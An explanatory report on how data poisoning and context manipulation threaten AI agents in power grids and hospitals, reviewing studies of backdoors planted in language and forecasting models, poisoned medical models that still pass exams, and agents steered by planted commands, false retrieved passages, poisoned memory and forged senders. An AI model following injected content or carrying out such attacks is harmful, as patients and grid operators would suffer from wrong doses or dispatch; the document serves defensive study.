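# Data poisoning and manipulated context data as a threat to AI agents in critical infrastructure

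## Which data do AI agents in power grids and hospitals act on?

Data poisoning and context manipulation both change what an AI system does by altering its data rather than its program. Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data a model learns from, either in its first training or in later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). This changes the model itself. Context manipulation leaves the model unchanged and alters its context data, which is everything the finished model receives when it makes a decision, such as readings, records, retrieved documents, the output of other software and stored notes. AI systems in power grids and hospitals work from data that other people and machines collected, so either method can lead to a wrong decision that cuts off electricity or harms a patient.

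Attackers can also breach confidentiality by copying patient files, or take away availability by locking a hospital out of its records with ransomware. An integrity attack changes the data while the systems keep running. Staff notice an outage within minutes, but they may never notice a potassium result of 4.1 millimoles per litre where the analyser measured 6.1. The false value is normal, while the true one can require urgent treatment.

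### How an agent differs from a forecast or an alarm

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, such as calling tools. It differs from a fixed alarm rule and a forecasting model, both of which can also help monitor a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors adjust using a clotting test called the INR. The alarm rule alerts staff if the latest INR exceeds a preset limit. The forecasting model takes a fixed set of inputs and only returns a number, such as the patient's risk of bleeding. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that could follow the INR over time, look for a new drug or missed doses that would explain a drift, and match the urgency of its alert to the problem. A person would have to consent before any change of dose. All three can serve as clinical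 decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice, such as a diagnosis, an alert or a dose.

A simple alarm depends on one number, and a forecasting model depends on a list of inputs that its developers fixed. An agent chooses its sources as it works, so defenders cannot list in advance everything that will influence a decision. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* points out that conventional automation runs fixed logic on structured inputs, while agents reason across unstructured data. Because that data includes free text, a sentence in a referral letter can influence an agent's decision as much as a laboratory value.

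### From the sensor to the power plant

Generation has to match consumption at every moment, and grid operators keep the two in balance largely from measurements they never take themselves. The measurements travel through operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. If an agent advised on balancing, the data would reach it and pass beyond it roughly like this:

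1. Sensors in substations and power plants measure voltage, current, power and the position of switches. Utility technicians set the calibration and scaling, and manufacturers supply the devices' internal software.
2. Telemetry, the measurements that equipment sends automatically, carries the readings to a control centre. Anyone who controls a field device, a communications gateway or the receiving server can change them on the way. Operators can also enter a value by hand when a sensor fails.
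3. State estimation turns many imperfect measurements into one picture of voltages and flows. It relies on a model of the network, which engineers edit when lines or equipment change.
4. Forecasting software predicts demand and the output of wind and solar plants. The utility's own staff maintain the history of past demand, but the weather data often come from an outside supplier.
5. The agent reads some or all of this, along with maintenance requests, operating procedures and past cases. Plant owners and transmission companies write the requests, and the operator's staff write the procedures. The agent may also write for itself, in persistent memory: notes it stores in one session and retrieves in later ones.
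6. Dispatch instructions tell each plant how much to produce. Market software calculates them, operators can override them, and the plants' response comes back as new telemetry.

The third link has its own defence, bad-data detection, which flags measurements that differ from the state estimate by more than noise explains. In false data injection, attackers send falsified measurements, and they often try to evade this test by altering several readings together so that they still agree with one another.

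Small errors in weather forecasts can also be expensive for utilities. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, is adopting a Google weather model to improve its demand forecasts. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, Santee Cooper's chief financial officer told reporters that a one-degree variance in the forecast can change the utility's power needs by about 100 megawatts, and that emergency purchases can cost up to $100,000 an hour. She was describing ordinary forecast error, but the same figures would apply to a one-degree error that someone introduced deliberately.

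### From the blood sample to the clinician

The hospital chain is shorter, but many more people can write to it.

1. A laboratory analyser measures the sample. Laboratory staff calibrate it, and the manufacturer's engineers service it, sometimes over a remote connection.
2. The laboratory's information system matches the result to a patient and an order, and releases it. Technologists can correct results, and administrators can edit the rules under which the system releases routine values without anyone looking at them.
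3. The electronic patient record receives the result through interface software that translates between the two systems. Doctors, nurses, pharmacists, outside clinics and often patients themselves add to the same record.
4. The agent retrieves what it judges relevant from the record and perhaps from guidelines or other applications. Whoever maintains those outside sources now writes to the agent's context as well.
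5. The clinician reads the result or the advice, decides, and enters a note or an order, which becomes part of the record that the agent reads next time.

Software also writes data at the third link. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) lists a product from the records company eClinicalWorks that reads incoming faxes and files laboratory results in the matching patient's chart. A value that arrives this way has passed through another institution, a fax line and a text-recognition program. To see this, a later reader needs the value's provenance, the record of where it came from, what it passed through and who changed it. If the chart keeps only the number, a faxed result may look identical to one straight from the hospital's own analyser.

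The fourth link is getting longer. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that Epic, a leading American supplier of patient-record software, launched a feature in October 2026 that lets its agents fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. Each connection gives the agents more to work with but also adds a supplier whose data the hospital has to trust.

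### Altering what a model learns, or what it reads

The links above supply context data. Training data reach the model earlier, often at a vendor's site, and repairing the damage from poisoned training data requires different steps than repairing the damage from manipulated context data.

| | Data poisoning | Context manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model itself | The information given to an unchanged model |
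| How long the effect lasts | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | One decision, or as long as the false item stays where the agent can retrieve it |
| What undoing it requires | Finding the bad training data and retraining without them, or switching to a sound model | Correcting the item and every copy of it, then reviewing the decisions that relied on it |

Data poisoning is harder to reverse than manipulation of context data. It can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that if a hospital buys a compromised model, ordinary safety training may not remove the backdoor. Few hospitals could avoid the problem by training their own model. Training a large language model (the kind behind chatbots, which learns from vast amounts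 of text) costs too much for most developers, so they adapt models that others made.

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025), describes utilities building AI themselves, buying products that already contain it, or installing it inside devices such as smart meters. Smaller utilities mostly buy, and they often lack the bargaining power to make a supplier change its product. They probably could not insist on inspecting its training data either.

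The two attacks become harder to distinguish over time. Persistent memory is context data, but a false note in it can steer an agent for months without any change to the model. Context data is also often used later for training. For example, the developers of the California grid operator's new review tool trained its underlying models on historical outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. The tool also looks up past requests and procedures when it answers a question. A false entry in that archive could therefore distort the tool's answers immediately and, if nobody caught it, affect the next version of the model.

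### What is in use in 2026, and with how much authority

The harm false data can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do with them. An advising agent produces a summary, a flag or a draft, and a person decides. An acting agent itself files a result, books an appointment, places an order or moves a switch. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* draws the line between drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve and placing an order autonomously.

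The best-documented agents in grid operations advise human staff. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of that state's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Plant and line owners send it outage requests, which ask to take equipment out of service, usually for maintenance. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports more than 500 new requests a day for generation and 200 for transmission, which take analysts about 40 hours to review. Several agents now share the work. One checks the next day's requests overnight and writes a report that flags anomalies, another answers questions about procedures with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts as conditions change. The system processes more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation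 and keep final authority. Some of the agents are labelled "autonomous", which here means that events can trigger them without a person asking. The paper doesn't describe them switching equipment.

Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, the company that sells the system, and his article is partly an advertisement for it. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, writing for CAISO during the pilot stage in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, agree with OATI that operators would keep the final decision and say the AI's suggestions would "remain advisory". Their article predates the claims about speed and daily use, so it cannot confirm them. Those claims rest on OATI's report of a conference panel where Gopinathan spoke. Neither article gives the share of faulty requests that the agents miss, which is the figure a security reviewer would want most.

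According to CAISO's article, staff check every entry because the details of each request are used in studies of the grid's reliability and in running the electricity market. A false date or capacity that they missed would enter those calculations.

Outside California, little information is available, even to regulators. On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reported that the audit covers gas, water and electric utilities, which must list every use of AI and disclose their policies for it. The commission named cyberattacks among its concerns and, as quoted by Utility Dive, conceded that the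 true extent of AI in utility operations "remains unclear". The uses it named were mostly predictions and inspections, such as outage forecasts and the analysis of drone images of vegetation near power lines.

The resulting inventories may include systems that are not agents. The commission defines an AI system as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so a demand forecaster counts as well as an agent.

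Connecticut's attorney general asked for a similar review in October, including how much human oversight each system has. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), he said that utilities certainly use AI but that the public cannot learn how much. Santee Cooper has said that it will use agents to carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but declined to say which ones. None of these utilities is publicly known to have an agent dispatching power, but the record is too incomplete to rule it out elsewhere.

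Hospitals have more agents in use than power grids, and most of them do office work. Of the 29 systems that Xu and colleagues catalogued, 20 had no peer-reviewed evaluation, and no prospective study had measured the effect of any of the 29 on care.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents*, the chief digital officer of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, said the group had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. An executive at Northwestern Medicine said high-stakes clinical use was "in the first inning".

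The agents that are involved in patient care mainly summarise records. At Advocate Health, one reviews a patient's history, medications and progress notes so that a pharmacist can verify an order faster, according to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026). ECU Health in North Carolina uses another to brief the nurses who arrange transfers, and reports that it saves about 20 hours of chart review a week and has produced no hallucinations (invented statements) so far. Checking for hallucinations shows whether a summary matches the record, so it would not catch a faithful summary of an altered record. Becker's Hospital Review's *Duke Health’s answer to EHR information overload* describes Scout, a Duke Health tool that condenses a whole patient record in one to three minutes and links every claim to its source in the chart. The links help a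 doctor catch the tool's mistakes, but they would not show that the chart itself had been altered.

Some hospital products have begun to act on the data they read. An Epic executive described a tool that reads a chest X-ray report, enters an incidental finding in the patient's record and schedules the follow-up appointment, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. A person can easily cancel an unneeded appointment. It would be worse if someone deleted a real finding from the report, because the tool would not schedule a follow-up and the patient would appear to have a clear scan.

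Human approval is therefore a better safeguard against an agent's bad reasoning than against bad data. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* places decision support in its second-highest risk tier because errors can influence treatment even when a clinician signs off. A pharmacist who checks an agent's summary against the chart can catch the agent's mistakes but cannot tell whether the chart itself is correct. Checking the chart requires independent data from a source that an attacker who controls the chart cannot also alter, such as a fresh blood sample run on a separate analyser. Such checks take time and sometimes produce a false rejection, blocking a safe action or flagging a sound record. In a hospital, this can delay a correctly prescribed drug.

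## How can poisoned training data change a model that still passes its tests?

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes them step by step until the model's outputs are close to the outcomes in the data. A simple demand forecast may have two parameters and a large language model has billions, but the data determine them in both cases. Anyone who can change the data therefore has some control over the model.

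Suppose a utility forecasts peak demand from temperature by fitting a straight line to five past days. At 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34 degrees Celsius, demand peaked at 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400 megawatts. The line rises by 50 megawatts per degree, so the forecast for a 36-degree day is 1,500 megawatts. Now someone changes the demand record for the hottest day from 1,400 to 1,200 megawatts, leaving the weather data and the forecasting software untouched. Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the line with the smallest total of squared errors. That line now rises by only 30 megawatts per degree, and the forecast for 36 degrees falls to 1,340 megawatts. If customers still behave as before, the forecast is 160 megawatts too low at 36 degrees but only 40 megawatts too low at 30 degrees.

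A real forecasting model trains on years of records, so one altered day would matter much less. An attacker has to alter more days or choose them better.

### What an attacker can aim for

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model worse at everything. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a 2026 review of attacks on AI in connected industrial equipment, describes an experiment in which synthetic samples in the training set cut a model's accuracy from 99.8% to 63.5%. Any routine test would expose a drop that large.

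A targeted attack causes errors only on chosen cases. *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances* compares targeted and untargeted attacks on a model that sorts electrical disturbances by type. Several participants train the model jointly without pooling their data (federated learning). Malicious participants can lower its accuracy on every type of disturbance (untargeted) or only on the types that accompany critical grid events (targeted). The targeted attack is harder to notice because the model still classifies the other types normally.

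A backdoor makes a model fail only on inputs that contain its trigger, which could be a phrase in a referral letter or a slight, deliberate pattern in a series of meter readings.

One optimisation problem with two levels covers all these aims. The attacker chooses some data, and the developer then trains on them:

$$\max_{P \in B} \; A(\theta^{*}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\, \in\, D \cup P} L(f_{\theta}(x),\, y)$$

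- $D$ is the honest training data, and $P$ is the poisoned data that the attacker adds.
- $B$ is the set of additions the attacker could get away with. It limits how many examples $P$ can contain and how odd they can look.
- $x$ is an input, such as a patient's results, and $y$ is the recorded outcome, such as the diagnosis.
- $f_{\theta}$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, so $f_{\theta}(x)$ is its output for $x$.
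- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from $y$.
- $\theta^{*}$ is the set of parameters with the smallest total loss over all the data, honest and poisoned. Training tries to find it.
- $A$ is the attacker's score for the finished model.

For general degradation, $A$ is the average error on all cases. For a targeted attack, it is the error on the chosen cases, and for a backdoor, it is how often the trigger produces the output the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to stay hidden must also keep the model's error on clean test cases about the same as it would have been without $P$.

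The attacker's problem is hard because $A$ depends on the result of training, so the attacker must train a model on a given $P$ to find out exactly what it would achieve. Researchers therefore take shortcuts. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) studies neural networks that replace dispatch software and predict the best power output for a given demand. It reduces the two levels to one, $\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, where the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ to the demand data $x$ that most increases the loss while the parameters $\theta$ stay fixed. A cap on the size of $\delta$ keeps the altered records from attracting attention. Once in use, a network trained on these records can produce settings that cost more than necessary or break the grid's operating limits.

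### How a good average hides a complete failure

Developers usually judge a model by its average accuracy on test cases kept out of training. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 10,000 patients, of whom 50 have a rare condition, and an attacker has made the model miss all 50. Those misses lower its average accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so the model can still pass.

| | Sound model | Poisoned model |
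|---|---|---|
| Correct among 9,950 other patients | 9,460 | 9,460 |
| Correct among 50 patients with the rare condition | 40 | 0 |
| Correct overall | 9,500 (95.0%) | 9,460 (94.6%) |

On a test of this size, chance alone typically moves a score of 95% by about 0.2 percentage points. A fall of 0.4 points would worry few people, and they would notice it only if they had the unpoisoned model's score for comparison.

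An average can also hide large forecast errors. A demand forecast that is wrong by 2% on 360 days of the year and by 10% on the five hottest has an average error of 2.1%. The operator probably has the least spare generating capacity on those five days.

Scoring the rare condition separately would expose the attack, because the model used to get 40 of the 50 cases right and now gets none, but the tester has to know which group to score. Hospitals can divide patients by age, diagnosis, drug, ward and scanner, and by every combination of these, and most of the resulting groups are too small to score reliably. Separate scores also fail to reveal a backdoor, because it affects only inputs that contain the trigger, and an ordinary test set has none.

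### Poisoned forecasts on the grid

Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, handle tampered load records with robust regression, which limits the effect of a few wildly wrong records on the fitted model. They write each recorded value as the sum of the model's prediction, ordinary noise and a third term, $z$, which is zero for an untampered record and large for a corrupted one. Their method estimates $z$ together with the model. In the five-day example, a perfect estimate would put $z$ at −200 for the hottest day and zero for the others, and the line would again rise by 50 megawatts per degree. They found that the method made forecasts substantially more robust on a real load-forecasting task under simulated data attacks.

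This kind of attack damages every forecast to some degree. Backdoors in forecasting models are newer and more selective. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted them in models that forecast the output of small energy sources, such as solar panels, on local distribution networks. If the recent measurements contain the trigger, the model produces a false forecast, which the software that plans the network's operation then uses. In simulations, the attack disrupted all three planning tasks they tested.

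Their attack caused a smaller deviation in the forecast than BackTime, an earlier attack on forecasting models, but a larger loss in operation. They had chosen the timing and shape of the false forecast for its effect on the network, whereas BackTime aimed only to make the forecast match a preset pattern. A utility deciding whether to accept a forecasting model would therefore learn more by running the forecasts through its planning software and comparing costs and limit violations than by checking the model's average error.

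The attack is hard to carry out in practice because the attacker must tamper with the training data and later with the telemetry, so that the trigger appears in the measurements the finished model receives. Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker can observe the inputs and outputs of both the forecasting model and the planning software, though not the model's internal design. An insider or a supplier might have that much access, but few outsiders would.

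*Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes backdoors that distort a forecast at a chosen time after the trigger, rather than immediately. On a weather dataset, the paper's measure of the gap between the forecast and the attacker's intended pattern averaged 3.48, compared with 23.22 for BackTime. The rest of the forecast stayed highly accurate, so an operator who compared the next hour's forecast with what happened would see nothing wrong.

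### Backdoors from 250 documents

Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This made poisoning a large language model seem unrealistic, because it would take an enormous volume of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the percentage matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for the larger ones. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

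With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, while 100 were not enough at any size. The trained models produced gibberish when the trigger was present and wrote normally without it. The trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already means visibly degraded text. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

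A 6.9-billion-parameter model also learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. In fine-tuning, the researchers taught a model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to this backdoor.

Staff in a control room or hospital ward would notice gibberish at once and would not act on it. A plausible but wrong dose for one kind of patient would be dangerous, but Souly and colleagues did not test anything like that. They leave backdoors that make agents take harmful actions in particular contexts for later work. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters, and that earlier research found more complex behaviours harder to plant than gibberish.

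The study also leaves open whether the backdoors would last, because Souly and colleagues did not realistically reproduce the further training that developers give a model before release. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. They call the earlier evidence inconclusive. One study found that gibberish backdoors survived later training, but its larger models were trained on less text than is usual for their size. Backdoors also survived safety training in the Anthropic experiments, but they had not been planted during initial training.

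Getting poisoned documents into the training data may be harder than writing them. Anthropic argues that access was already the main obstacle for attackers, since anyone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer to add more poisoned text. Attackers can, however, tamper with public sources. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

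### Medical models that give bad advice and pass medical exams

In a 2025 study in Nature Medicine, Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset for language models, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). The attack used no trigger; the model simply learned false information. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where some of the researchers work, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data, or one token in 100,000, significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Goh and colleagues note that the poisoned models still scored about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks.

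That share is about six times the share that was enough to make the 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish, but the two figures are hard to compare because the attacks had such different aims. The experiment does not show that a fixed number of false articles would work at any scale. It also does not show harm to patients, because the researchers judged only the models' text. Carew, who reviewed the study for physicians, considers its reliance on a single training dataset a significant limitation.

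Alber and colleagues also built a filter to defend against poisoning. It flags any statement by a model that has no match in a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. According to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a news report on the study, the filter could catch about nine-tenths of the harmful content. The researchers report an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct. The two figures imply that roughly one flag in five is wrong. The filter checks a model's output but leaves the model itself poisoned, and it can be no more current than its database.

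Most hospitals would meet poisoning at a later stage, when they or a vendor fine-tune an existing model. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on summaries of 1,000 real discharge notes and tested them on 200 more. The poisoned training answers argued against COVID-19 vaccination, recommended a dangerous drug combination (ibuprofen with warfarin) or ordered unnecessary scans. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

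| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | On clean answers | On poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Recommends the dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Recommends an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |
| Exam score (MedQA), vaccine model | 81.9% | 78.9% |
| Exam score (MedQA), drug model | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| Exam score (MedQA), scan model | 80.2% | 81.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the poisoned models perform at the same level as clean ones on medical benchmarks, which is a slight overstatement. On one benchmark, PubMedQA, the drug model scored 67.7% after clean training and 61.2% after poisoned training, a gap about three times its sampling error. But the three clean models ranged from 61.6% to 67.7% on that test, so a hospital that had only the poisoned model would have no reason to suspect its score of 61.2%.

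These models had no trigger, so the bad advice appeared for ordinary patients. A tester who asked 20 questions about vaccination would have found it. The medical exams missed it because their questions covered other topics.

The attacks also needed a large share of poisoned training examples. The more poisoned examples the researchers used, the more often the bad advice appeared, and for CT and X-ray recommendations the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. Yang and colleagues suggest that complex tasks, in which the model must also justify its wrong answer, require a larger share than the simple tasks in earlier research.

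### Are 100 to 500 samples enough in health care?

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that attackers can compromise health-care AI with as few as 100 to 500 poisoned samples, regardless of the size of the training set. They put the typical success rate at 60% or more.

The numbers come from a synthesis of 41 security studies, many of which did not involve medicine, and the synthesis included no new experiments. Much of the evidence on image models comes from CIFAR and ImageNet, which are collections of everyday pictures, along with some medical images. The evidence on language models comes from standard text datasets and artificial feedback, and the evidence on scheduling agents comes from simulations. Together, this evidence shows that small amounts of poison can work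 on the kinds of model that hospitals use, but it does not measure what would happen to a particular hospital's system, with its own data and checks.

The range of 100 to 500 also fits poorly with the experiments above. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough in any of the models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch. In the medical fine-tuning study, 75% of the 1,000 training examples would be 750. But Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to bias a model's output after a trigger phrase. The number needed seems to depend on the stage of training, the behaviour and whether there is a trigger. The range is therefore a fair warning that a small number can be enough, but a poor estimate of how many a particular attack would need.

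Abtahi and colleagues describe eight hypothetical attacks on health care. In one, an insider adds about 250 images to a radiology training set of a million, and the model begins to miss pneumonia in one demographic group. Staff could mistake the pattern for a known disparity in care and not investigate further. In another, hired patients give false medical histories, which documentation software records and later models learn from. The other six involve operating-room schedules, medication advice, a shared pathology model, organ allocation, triage in a crisis and a compromised vendor. The authors rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for three, reserving high for scenarios that health-care studies directly support. Their estimate that many such attacks would go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months is also expert judgement.

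The paper's point about insiders is more persuasive than its numbers. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators add to training data as part of their jobs, so a malicious one would not have to break into anything. Privacy law could also slow an investigation that compares records across many patients, although the paper describes this as an operational hurdle that hospitals can overcome.

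### Looking for poison before deployment

A developer can screen the training data, scan the finished model for backdoors, or compare the model with one known to be clean.

Screening works best against crude tampering. In the industrial experiment where poisoning cut accuracy to 63.5%, filtering the data brought it back to 96.7%, still three points below the original. The same review describes subtler poisoning that succeeded in 20% to 60% of attempts against several kinds of detector, and a defence that recovered only 10% to 20%. Robust regression has a breakdown point, a share of corrupted records beyond which it can no longer guarantee a good fit, and Song and Wang warn that deliberate attacks can corrupt far more records than accidents do. Rejecting genuine data would also harm a utility, because a record heat wave looks like an outlier, and a forecasting model that never trained on one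 will probably handle the next one badly.

Text is harder to screen than load data. A false medical article can be fluent and well formatted, and Goh and colleagues consider it impractical for experts to read an entire training set. They want developers to document the data's provenance instead, including any filters applied. For a model fine-tuned on patient records, this means naming the source systems and the dates of the notes. Provenance would help against text from an unknown website, but it does much less against an insider, whose poisoned records come from the right system on the right date. Souly and colleagues cite work that trained a model to give a planted response to a secret prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training text, so a filter that searched for them would find nothing.

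A backdoor scan searches the finished model for a trigger, a small addition to the input that changes the output in the same way across many unrelated inputs. The number of possible additions is enormous, and trying one that is close to the trigger may not expose the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tested their backdoored models with phrases that resembled the trigger, the models nearly always behaved normally, so a scanner that tried similar phrases would probably have passed them.

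Rewording the input is an easier test, since advice that changes with the wording is suspect. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased the prompts, the success of the fine-tuning attack fell by an average of 43% in GPT-4o but only 17% in the open model Llama-3.3. If the attacker had included paraphrases in the poisoned training data, the average reductions were only 10% for GPT-4o and almost zero for Llama. Asking GPT-4 to judge the answers did not work either, as it correctly distinguished clean from malicious responses less than 1% of the time.

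Goh and colleagues put more hope in tests of clinical reasoning, arguing that a poisoned model may answer an exam question correctly but is more likely to reveal its faulty logic when it has to plan a patient's care in several steps. This is plausible, but Yang and colleagues found that poisoned models wrote convincing justifications for their wrong advice. To catch the poisoning, a test would have to include the affected decision and have a grader who knew the right answer. The proposal to add local cases, such as the mix of patients a particular emergency department sees, would make that somewhat more likely.

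Comparing a model with a clean one gives the clearest signal of poisoning. Yang and colleagues found that the largest values among the parameters that fine-tuning added to Llama-3.3 grew with the share of poisoned examples. Scaling down the large values reduced unnecessary X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72% but helped less on other tasks. They compared models trained with 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned examples, so it is unclear whether a few hundred among millions would detectably change these values. Judging whether a model's values are unusually large also requires a clean reference, which could be an earlier version if that was not poisoned as well. Abtahi and colleagues propose that hospitals keep comparing the answers of several models after deployment, but they describe their own version of this defence as unvalidated.

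Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned data first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the model. This advantage belongs mainly to the developer, since a hospital or small utility that buys a finished model without its training data can't screen that data or trace a bad output back to the examples behind it. Goh and colleagues recommend that a hospital's security staff verify the vendor's records of data and model provenance, along with its backdoor tests, before clinical use. If a model passes the early checks but fails a later one, they advise escalating it for investigation rather than simply rejecting it, since the failure may be the only visible sign of an attack designed to pass the checks.

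## How do false documents, tool outputs and memories steer an agent?

Context manipulation leaves the model unchanged, so a scan of the model would not detect it. The harm depends partly on how the agent's software assembles its context.

### How software assembles an agent's context

Suppose a doctor asks a hospital agent whether a patient's warfarin dose needs to change. The software around the language model builds up one long text, roughly like this:

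1. It starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which also describe the tools the model can call.
2. It searches the agent's persistent memory for notes that resemble the doctor's request and adds the closest ones.
3. It adds the request itself.
4. The model's output may call for a tool, such as a search of laboratory results. The software runs the search and appends the result to the text.
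5. The model processes the longer text and either calls for another tool, such as a search of the hospital's guidelines, or gives its answer.

By the time the model answers, its input is a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's rules, the doctor's question, a faxed letter and a note from last month. Any part of that sequence can affect the answer. Tags mark where a tool's result begins, and punctuation and field names within the result separate a note's author, date and text.

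Well-written conventional software enforces such boundaries. A database, for example, stores a comment as a comment, whatever words it contains. A language model has only learned from training to treat the parts of its context differently, so it usually does, but this is not guaranteed. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) describes this process and treats the missing boundary as the root cause of attacks through an agent's context.

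### A planted command and a planted fact

In the best-known attack of this kind, a web page or an email contains a command, such as to forward confidential messages, and the model follows it as if the user had given it. Developers now train models to ignore commands in retrieved data, and some add filters that search incoming text for them. When Choi and colleagues ran 935 existing attacks of this type against an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, only 0.2% succeeded even without an added filter, though newly written attacks might succeed more often.

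A planted false fact can steer an agent without containing a command. For example, an attacker could plant a note that a patient on warfarin has stopped taking amiodarone, a heart drug that strengthens warfarin's effect. If the patient still takes amiodarone, an agent that relies on the note could recommend too much warfarin while doing exactly what the doctor asked. A filter cannot recognise the note as false from its wording, because the same sentence is true of other patients.

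### Poisoned documents in a retrieval store

A retrieval store is a collection of documents that an agent searches for passages related to its task, such as a utility's operating procedures. The software usually converts each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the question too, and scores each passage $d$ against the question $q$ by the angle between their vectors:

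$$s(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

A score closer to 1 means the passage matches the question better. The software then adds the few highest-scoring passages to the context.

Suppose a retrieval system adds the three highest-scoring passages to the model's context, and the best genuine passages score 0.83, 0.79 and 0.74. A false passage that scores 0.81 replaces the one at 0.74. If the replaced passage contained the correct limit for a piece of equipment, the model no longer has anything in its context that contradicts the false one.

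Retrieval scores measure how similar a document is to the question, not whether it is true. A poisoned document therefore has to resemble the questions the attacker expects and change the model's answer once retrieved. A large document store gives less protection than its size suggests, because 10,000 procedures on other subjects will score lower than a false one on the right subject. Many of the people who supply an agent's documents could add a false one without breaking into any system, and collections of medical guidelines have the same weakness.

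Some agents also retrieve records of their own past tasks and use them as examples to imitate. *MemoryGraft* (2025) found that poisoned records cause a lasting change in behaviour without any trigger. In an earlier attack, AgentPoison, the agent retrieved the poisoned record only when a chosen phrase appeared in the request. This works much like a backdoor, although the model is unchanged. But the attacker must be able to write directly to the agent's memory store and get the phrase into another person's request, which few outsiders could do.

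### Forged senders and sources

Choi and colleagues showed that an attacker can forge metadata, such as a message's sender, without touching the real field. This can undermine instructions that tell an agent whom to trust. For example, if a grid operator told its agent to accept changes to an outage request only from the plant's owner, the agent would rely on the sender field to identify the owner.

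An email system fills in the sender itself, but an attacker can write anything in the body, including text that imitates the start of a second message from someone the user trusts. The email software correctly treats all of this as the body of one message, but a language model may process it as two messages and attribute the second to the trusted sender. Conventional software would accept such a forgery only if the punctuation matched its format exactly, whereas language models often accepted rough imitations too.

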